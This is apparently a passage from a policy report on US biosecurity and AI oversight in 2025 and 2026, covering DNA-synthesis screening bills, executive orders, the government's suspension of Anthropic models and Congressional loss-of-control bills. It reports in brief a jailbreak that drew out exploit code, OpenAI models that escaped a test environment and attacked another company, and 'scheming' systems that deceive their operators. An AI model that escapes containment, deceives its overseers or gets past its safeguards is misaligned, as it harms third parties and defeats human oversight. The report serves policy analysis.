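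Half of those 18 are reports, letters, strategies or announcements. The rest are three executive orders, the 2024 framework, and five bills that have not become law.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356) | Hickenlooper (D), Budd (R) | July 2023 | Did not advance |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (H.R. 4702, S. 2400) | Eshoo (D), Markey (D) | July 2023 | Did not advance |
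| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 9194, then H.R. 3029) | Caraveo (D), then Salinas (D), with McCormick (R) both times | August 2024, again in April 2025 | Had not advanced by early 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | January 2026 | Not enacted by 12 November 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Members of both parties | 2026 | Not enacted by 12 November 2026 |

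The bill from Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Amy Klobuchar was the first bipartisan bill that would require private companies to screen orders, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States would have to check sequences and verify customers who ordered dangerous ones. The Commerce Department would list the dangerous sequences, paying special attention to those that could cause a pandemic. Cotton is one of the Senate's fiercest critics of China, and Klobuchar had worked with Cruz on the Take It Down Act. Their bill would extend screening under Trump's order further than the White House policy does.

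NTI saw strengths in both the Senate bill and H.R. 10197, and on 12 November it was still urging the sponsors and committee leaders to combine them. Its preferred version would have Commerce issue binding rules within a year and revisit them every two years, and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. The open letter had asked Congress to act "this session", but NTI's target was early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

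Supporters could also try to attach a screening requirement to the annual defence bill, as Young and Padilla did with their proposal on biological data. But the requirement would impose a duty on every seller, unlike their proposal, which would help companies and scientists with better data.

Proposals have kept accumulating. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, includes an appendix of about 15 pages on legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI. Two Democratic state legislators also introduced screening bills. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, introduced one there in January 2025, and Marc Berman introduced another in California in February 2026. The open letter encouraged states to act but asked them to follow existing federal and industry guidelines, so that sellers would not face conflicting rules.

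### Two readings of the delay

One reading of the long gap is that both administrations wanted the same thing and the second took time to improve it. The policy's content supports this reading. The review that produced the 2023 guidance began under Trump, Biden's officials finished it, and Trump's officials later kept its threshold of 50 nucleotides. They also kept Biden's method of working through federal grants. Trump had revoked the AI order behind the framework and could easily have let the framework lapse, but he asked for a stricter one. The new version was stricter on verification, penalties and control of benchtop machines.

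The other reading is that biosecurity was a low priority for the administration despite its supportive statements. The White House missed the president's deadline and left researchers without clear rules in the meantime. The promised strategy for private buyers had not appeared by June 2026, and the November policy only encourages sellers to screen those buyers. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts had stalled important biosecurity work at the health department, although OSTP was responsible for the screening framework. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* described the administration as reviving biosecurity efforts years after cutting the departments that handled them. Its policy on high-risk biological research came out only in July 2026, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy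 calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), so DNA screening was not the only biological policy to move slowly.

Administrations of both parties were slow, however. The government left the 2010 guidance in place for 13 years. NIST and Homeland Security had nearly 15 months under Biden to deliver the standards and tests he had ordered, but they did not. Part of the problem is technical. In 2010 officials declined to compile a database of dangerous sequences beyond the regulated pathogens because they thought it infeasible, and in 2024 an industry working group complained that governments still had not made clear which sequences to flag. The work is hard and few voters ask about it, so any administration can postpone it with little political consequence.

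There is better evidence that the two administrations shared an aim than that either saw it as urgent. Even with a shared aim, the policy is fragile, since a later president can revise it and its text calls for a review at least every four years.

NIST has until October 2027 to write the standards, approve the software, build the list and start testing suppliers, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told Science that the agency had a lot to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain, according to 王. If Congress does not pay for the work, laboratories will have to buy from certified suppliers while NIST lacks the staff to certify them.

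## Federal oversight of AI models after January 2025

DNA screening outlasted the change of administration because Trump ordered a stricter version of it. Biden had set rules for the AI models themselves in an October 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and did not replace the rules. By the summer of 2026, however, his administration was asking developers for early access to their models, and it had forced one company to take two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. The government resumed oversight mainly because of hacking, and biology played a much smaller part.

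### What Biden's order required

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The definition's examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

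The reporting duty applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, companies were to report on a short list of dangers. The list began with help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, followed by finding software flaws, influencing events, and self-replication.

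Officials could not use any of this to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order imposed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, and that both were small compared with what Trump's officials later assembled.

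Besides the DNA screening framework, Biden's order directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and the Pentagon to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. Homeland Security finished its assessment in 2024, and the Academies published their study in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

Trump revoked Biden's order through a broader one that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the reporting requirement, including the lower threshold for biological models. That threshold might have covered Evo 2, a model that researchers trained on DNA sequences and released a month later. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes Evo 2 as the largest biological model of its time and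 puts its training at 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which is more than 22 times Biden's biological threshold but about a forty-fourth of the general one.

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump told his staff to review the actions officials had taken under it and drop any that conflicted with his new policy. The AI Safety Institute survived, as did the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024 to let it test their models.

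| Measure from the Biden years | What the Trump administration did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the training, security and testing of large models | Revoked it in January 2025 | No compulsory replacement |
| Lower reporting threshold for biological models | Revoked it in January 2025 | No replacement |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and changed its mission | Still part of the Commerce Department |
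| Voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept them | Other developers have joined |
| DNA screening as a condition of federal grants | Ordered a replacement in May 2025 | Stricter policy, with full force due in October 2027 |
| Export controls on model weights | Rescinded them in May 2025 | Controls on two Anthropic models came and went in June 2026 |

### From safety to security

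Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Like Cruz, he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

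Vance still promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and he accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Many Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with rules on bias and speech, so the new administration was more likely to take a danger such as biological weapons seriously if officials could describe it as a matter of security.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government, write voluntary standards and oppose burdensome foreign rules. It would also test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

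Biological weapons were therefore among the few dangers that both administrations asked the same office to study. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had told the institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick's shorter list omitted the last two, which are closer to loss of control, but the words "such as" allowed CAISI to study them anyway.

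CAISI also began evaluating foreign models, a task that suited the rivalry with China. In September 2025 it published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing their performance, cost and security with those of American models. The assessment was easy to reconcile with Vance's speech because it placed no burden on American developers.

CAISI had little money for this work. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Biden asked for about $50 million for the next year, but Congress extended existing budgets instead of passing new ones. Even $50 million would have been modest for an office meant to test every leading model for several kinds of weapon, since biological tests in particular need specialists whom AI and drug companies also want to hire.

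### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included a section on biosecurity. The plan acknowledged that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. This was a fairly plain statement of the bioterrorism argument from an administration whose vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris AI summit that February that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

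The section recommended three measures, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reviewed. The government would enforce DNA screening as a condition of federal research grants, as Trump's May order had required. The White House science office would bring companies and officials together to find a way for sellers to share data about suspicious customers. CAISI would work with national security agencies to build and update tests of AI models.

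Data sharing, the newest of the three, was meant to catch orders split among several sellers, a problem Biden's framework had not fully addressed. Hopkins proposed that NIST appoint an outside body to run a database of suspicious orders. Sellers would report to it but could not look up one another's customers. She thought Congress would probably have to pay for the database.

Hopkins doubted that the government could afford to match the dozens of costly biological evaluations that companies were already running on each new model. She wanted CAISI to start with the worst outcomes, especially pandemics, identify which model abilities would make them more likely, and test for those.

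Hopkins distinguished between chatbots and specialized biological models. A chatbot mostly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, since it can explain how to make a known pathogen. A biological model can also increase the harm of a successful attack, for example by helping to design a pathogen that evades existing vaccines. The distinction is fading because chatbots can now operate biological models. Hopkins thought that a very small number of biological models deserved the same testing as frontier systems, and that CAISI should look for them and offer to help their developers. Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations had been a crude way to find such models.

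The plan also encouraged releasing open models and collecting more biological data, including the genomes of organisms on federal land. Hopkins supported better data but warned that a few datasets, such as those on how viruses spread or escape immunity, could help an attacker, and wanted the government to limit access to them. The plan did not resolve this conflict, and its recommendations were not binding outside government.

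The administration's spending on biodefence also fit poorly with the plan. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000. It also planned to move its emergency preparedness office, which Markey and Budd had wanted to study AI and biological weapons, into the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That August it wound down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, at the agency that manages BioShield purchases. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said such vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Scientists who opposed the cut pointed out that companies can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly, which would be valuable against an engineered virus.

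These cuts continued the dispute over COVID-19 and did not concern AI. But they made it harder to see the Action Plan as part of a general commitment to biodefence. The plan was meant to stop an attacker from getting DNA or useful advice, while the cuts reduced the country's ability to respond if prevention failed.

### Trump's proposal at the United Nations

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He introduced the idea by blaming reckless experiments abroad for COVID-19.

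In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation, arguing that it would expose American companies' secrets without catching countries that cheated. Barack Obama's administration declined to revive it. Trump was now promising the verification that both administrations had given up on, and presenting AI as part of the solution to a problem that others feared it would worsen.

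AI might help by searching trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and disease reports for signs of a hidden programme, and it could cover far more material than a team of inspectors. But it would still have to infer intent, as human inspectors would. The standard of "everyone can trust" would also be hard to meet, because Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation from an American model trained on American intelligence, and the United States would presumably not accept one from theirs.

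Trump's speech gave no budget, deadline or responsible agency, and his main order on AI security the following June did not mention the treaty. ChinaTalk's plan for US–Chinese cooperation on DNA screening, published before the two presidents met in September 2026, recommended keeping the subject out of the treaty's institutions to avoid old disputes there about who may inspect whom. On the scale of support, Trump's proposal counts as a statement. It is good evidence that he was comfortable naming biological weapons as a danger in public, but weak evidence that his government would spend money to counter them.

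### The June 2026 testing order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organizations. The Center for American Progress traces the administration's new interest in model testing to that announcement. Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump declined to sign it because it was too regulatory, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He signed a similar order with a 30-day period on 2 June.

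The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention biology, pathogens or weapons of mass destruction. The process has three main steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and codes, uses classified tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". If the model passes a certain threshold, the agency's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
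2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are in charge. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, and the order names no role for the health department. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

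The order differs from both Biden's and the Romney group's bill in which dangers count and what a developer must do.

| Feature | Biden's order (2023) | Romney group's bill (2024) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model qualifies | Computing used in training, with a lower threshold for biology | Computing used in training | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Cyber |
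| Developer's duty | Report training plans, security and test results | Build safeguards and wait up to 90 days for a review | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes, with a second review and an appeal | None |

Trump's method has an advantage over the other two because it directly tests what a model can do. Computing power is easy to measure, and a company knows the figure before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that developers can stay under a computing threshold, and that cheap additional training can make a model much more capable without crossing it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a direct test a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, although the administration declined to make the review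 mandatory.

The weakness of these tests is that they measure only hacking ability. A specialized biological model that cannot write an exploit would never meet the NSA's threshold, however useful it was to someone designing a virus. But the abilities of general-purpose models tend to improve together, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues from this that they are approaching a leap in biology similar to the one they made in cybersecurity. If so, the threshold would cover most of the chatbots that worry biosecurity specialists, but the agencies holding those models would be experts in hacking, and nobody would have asked them to examine the models' biological abilities.

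SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, also suggests why cybersecurity came first. A model can find a software flaw, then write and run code to exploit it, entirely on a computer. Biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so it is much less clear which chatbot answers should count as dangerous. A company can show officials a working exploit in minutes, but demonstrating a working pathogen would be unsafe. AI-enabled bioterrorism therefore still lacked the kind of evidence available for cybersecurity, as the Romney group had found in 2024.

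Congressional researchers also noted that the voluntary scheme might miss important models if a major developer declined to take part or if officials defined "covered" too narrowly. They found that the order depended on money agencies already had, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the 2027 fiscal year to run the order's clearinghouse for sharing information on software flaws. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift since Biden's order from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards protecting AI from outside threats. Federal policy still addressed loss of control, as a memorandum that Trump signed three days after his order required the AI that national security agencies use to be "steerable, and controllable".

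### How the government withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everybody. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

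Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited a flaw. Neither account mentions a biological concern.

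The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including an older small model of its own and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreigners blocked from Fable 5 could get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the flaws as minor, and officials who had just shut down a product used around the world had an interest in describing them as serious.

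Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change, and describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

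The Commerce Department had never before used its export control powers to control access to an AI model. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a rule needs, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the approach "novel" because the government seemed to be treating the model itself, and not just its weights or code, as the controlled item.

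Lawyers doubted this would hold up. The weights stay on servers, so Anthropic's users never receive them, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to some remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department itself had removed the most obvious alternative in May 2025, when it rescinded Biden's controls on model weights.

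The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the episode harder to interpret. The two had been fighting over a contract since February, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose them on other companies with similar models. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, which was not in a comparable dispute, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners. A grudge may have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic, but it does not explain why they wanted to control new models at all.

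Anthropic's later promises to the government went beyond the June order. It offered officials early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities "relevant to national security", so that they could test both the model and its safeguards. That wording would cover biological weapons, although the president's order had not asked for biological testing.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

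Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6. In early August officials finished the voluntary framework the June order called for but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress concluded that these steps together worked like a licensing system. After what happened to Anthropic, companies had reason to ask permission before releasing a model, even though the law did not require it.

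Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, argued two months later in the legal publication Lawfare that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Without the text, nobody outside can confirm whether the framework considers biological risk at all, and the order it rests on would give officials no particular reason to include it.

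Conservatives and libertarians made similar criticisms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order "de facto involuntary licensing". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that any choke point would eventually become a political tool. It preferred the existing practice of companies letting CAISI test models before release, which Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and several other leading developers had since joined.

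The critics on the left did not object to the power itself. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wanted Congress to let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's chief executive had also argued, days before the letter arrived, that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models if outside experts had assessed them and the law guarded against favouritism.

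The Romney group's bill had offered several of these protections through an open licensing process. Trump's administration had promised never to create a licensing process, but it ended up approving model releases in private because of hacking.

Even if the framework became compulsory, it would leave a large gap. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework excludes open models and depends on developers who are willing to cooperate. Someone planning a biological attack would have the most reason to choose an open model. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models.

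### Trump's "hoax" posts and the November policy

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI soon echoed him. Trump responded on Monday with six posts on his social network. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world as wilder than the investigations into his links with Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and said the country must not lose the AI race with China.

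Seven weeks later, on 5 November, Trump's White House issued its policy on DNA synthesis screening, which exists partly because AI may help people design pathogens. The two are easiest to reconcile if Trump was mocking fears of losing control of AI, such as robot armies, while the policy deals with misuse by people, such as terrorists. He had taken biological weapons seriously in his speech at the United Nations, and his administration had kept biosecurity on CAISI's list of risks.

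The wording of the posts complicates this reading. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes one in which Trump described the hoax as AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad". Taken literally, that would include AI-enabled bioterrorism. Trump writes loosely on social media, so the phrase is weak evidence of his view on any particular danger, but a Republican who wanted to ignore warnings about biological weapons could have cited it.

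Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had enormous regulatory power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His Commerce Department's actions in June were consistent with his claim about regulatory power. He rejected new laws that would bind AI developers and future presidents, but kept the discretion he had already used.

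The November policy did not test that position, because it requires nothing of AI developers. Trump could approve it without conceding anything to Amodei or slowing the race with China. ChinaTalk thought biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda after the Biden framework ended. It saw interest returning in 2026, after the Fable 5 affair and an incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts code. If ChinaTalk is right, alarm about hacking and uncontrolled AI helped revive a biological policy while the president was calling part of that alarm a hoax.

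## Congress in 2026: other dangers gain support and the rules stay in dispute

By 2026 members of both parties were also sponsoring bills on hacking and loss of control over AI, so biological weapons may not have been a special case. Two years earlier, the Romney group's framework dealt only with people who misuse AI. In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, wrote to Romney's office to object.

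MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but argued that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. Developers understand little of what happens inside their models, so they struggle to predict how the models will behave in new situations. MIRI cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although nobody at Microsoft intended it to.

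The omission affects when testing should happen. A terrorist needs access to a model, so a review before release addresses most of the danger of misuse, apart from theft. A model that acts by itself can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, so the institute wanted tests to begin during development. It warned that loss of control would be harder to test for than misuse. To test for misuse, specialists list dangerous tasks and see whether a novice can complete them with the model's help. A test for loss of control has to establish everything the model can do, and researchers had no reliable method for that.

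The institute also expected the framework's threshold of 10^26 computing operations to become outdated, because better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If that pace held, a developer in July 2026, 26 months after the letter, could match an older 10^26-operation model with roughly 10^25 operations (10^26 ÷ 2^(26/8)). Two of the later bills still used the 10^26 threshold.

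### How loss of control gained sponsors

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing on AI where Amodei testified, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the government should test for. The list starts with loss of control and includes weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. The bill does not contain the words "biological weapon", though weaponization would cover such weapons.

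The list also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Romney group had set jobs aside, but this bill's sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, put them in the same definition as terrorism. The bill would also have the Energy Department propose options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization. MIRI, which had criticized Romney's framework, welcomed this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously.

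Bills on loss of control therefore had sponsors from both parties before the best-known breach, in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. The draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, although the bill looked like a response to the attack.

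The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. It grew out of a draft they had published in June, which already covered models that get around oversight. The breach brought both bills publicity and a vivid example, but their sponsors had the idea before it happened.

In September, Solender reported, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down. That month Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. On 16 September seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to act on what they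 called warning shots. In their letter, quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they named infrastructure and the financial system as possible targets.

Most of these signatories had worked on AI for years, so their agreement shows less about Congress as a whole than about the small group that follows the subject. According to Roll Call, several Republican senators said AI regulation got no detailed discussion at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, even though the warnings dominated the news.

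The main evidence that biological weapons received special treatment comes from Ted Cruz. In 2023 he mocked talk of AI building weapons of mass destruction. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill with Senate majority leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar. On X, Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). He might have moved for other reasons, including Thune's involvement and the hacking incidents. But when he explained to his followers why he was helping to write rules for AI, he cited weapons rather than machines that escape control.

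Loss of control over AI fits the idea of a shared enemy less well than bioterrorism does. No politician defends a terrorist or a runaway AI system, but people will blame the company that built the system. That suits Hawley, who has attacked technology companies for years, but it is awkward for Republicans such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, who see the same companies as the country's best hope of beating China. Bills on loss of control could therefore attract Republican sponsors without the support of the party's leaders.

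### What the bills would require

All five main proposals had sponsors or negotiators from both parties. The Senate bill existed only as a private draft. Stan's description of it came from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The SAFE AI Act was an outline.

| Proposal | Dangers named | Main duties for developers | Who could stop a model | State laws |
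|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D), September 2025 | Loss of control, weaponization, deception, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | Take part in government tests; hand over code, data or weights on request | Energy Department runs the tests; no release without taking part | Not addressed |
| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R), July 2026 | Loss of control; deaths or damage from a model's unintended conduct | Keep the ability to slow or shut down a model | Homeland Security | No override reported |
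| FRONTIER Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), July 2026 | CBRN and cyber weapons, serious crimes by a model, loss of control | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, pass audits | Commerce secretary, by temporary order | Overrides state rules on the same duties |
| Senate draft: Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, with biological and nuclear threats singled out by Cruz | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
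| SAFE AI Act outline: Maloy (R), Jacobs and Beyer (D), November 2026 | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, accept outside checks | Federal government, in emergencies | States may go further |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the state laws in California and New York. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives almost the same threshold for catastrophic harm as California's SB 53. For weapons, the model's help counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". This resembles the idea of uplift, but a developer could argue that it excludes a tool that gathers scattered public information for an untrained person, which the Romney group had worried about.

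The duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years count as "large" and must also write and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an outside organization to assess their safeguards continuously. Because of the spending test, the rules can cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little.

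That organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary does not explain how to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. It says the new official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, could raise the thresholds by rule, but it mentions no power to lower them. MIRI had advised lowering them over time.

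### Who runs the tests and who can stop a release

President Trump's June order made testing voluntary, while most of these proposals would require some form of outside scrutiny. Hawley presented his bill as a modest step beyond the administration's informal testing. He told Roll Call that he was glad of that testing and wanted to "put a little more process around it". Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, preferred to let the industry design its own rules, with Congress perhaps writing some into law later.

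Supporters of mandatory testing disagreed about who should do it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run classified tests, drawing on its experience with nuclear secrets. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. Trahan said this would keep the work in public view instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". But each of the largest developers would choose and hire its own assessor, which might hesitate to offend a client. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Stan called the choice of tester the main dispute over the Senate draft.

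S. 2938 would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without joining its testing programme, but a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after receiving a report that it would help terrorists. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, and Congress would then have to pass another law to adopt them.

The Lieu–Moran bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow down or shut off an AI system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers that include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies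 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill would be better suited to stopping a runaway system than a terrorist, who might use a model that was working as its developer intended.

A shutdown order also comes too late once someone has learned from a model how to make a pathogen, though it may stop a hacking attack by an AI agent. Rules written for one danger can therefore do little about another, even when their sponsors call both catastrophic.

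The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards for companies. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The government would have to justify its decision at a hearing. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model that misbehaves during testing, which MIRI worried about in 2024 and OpenAI experienced in 2026.

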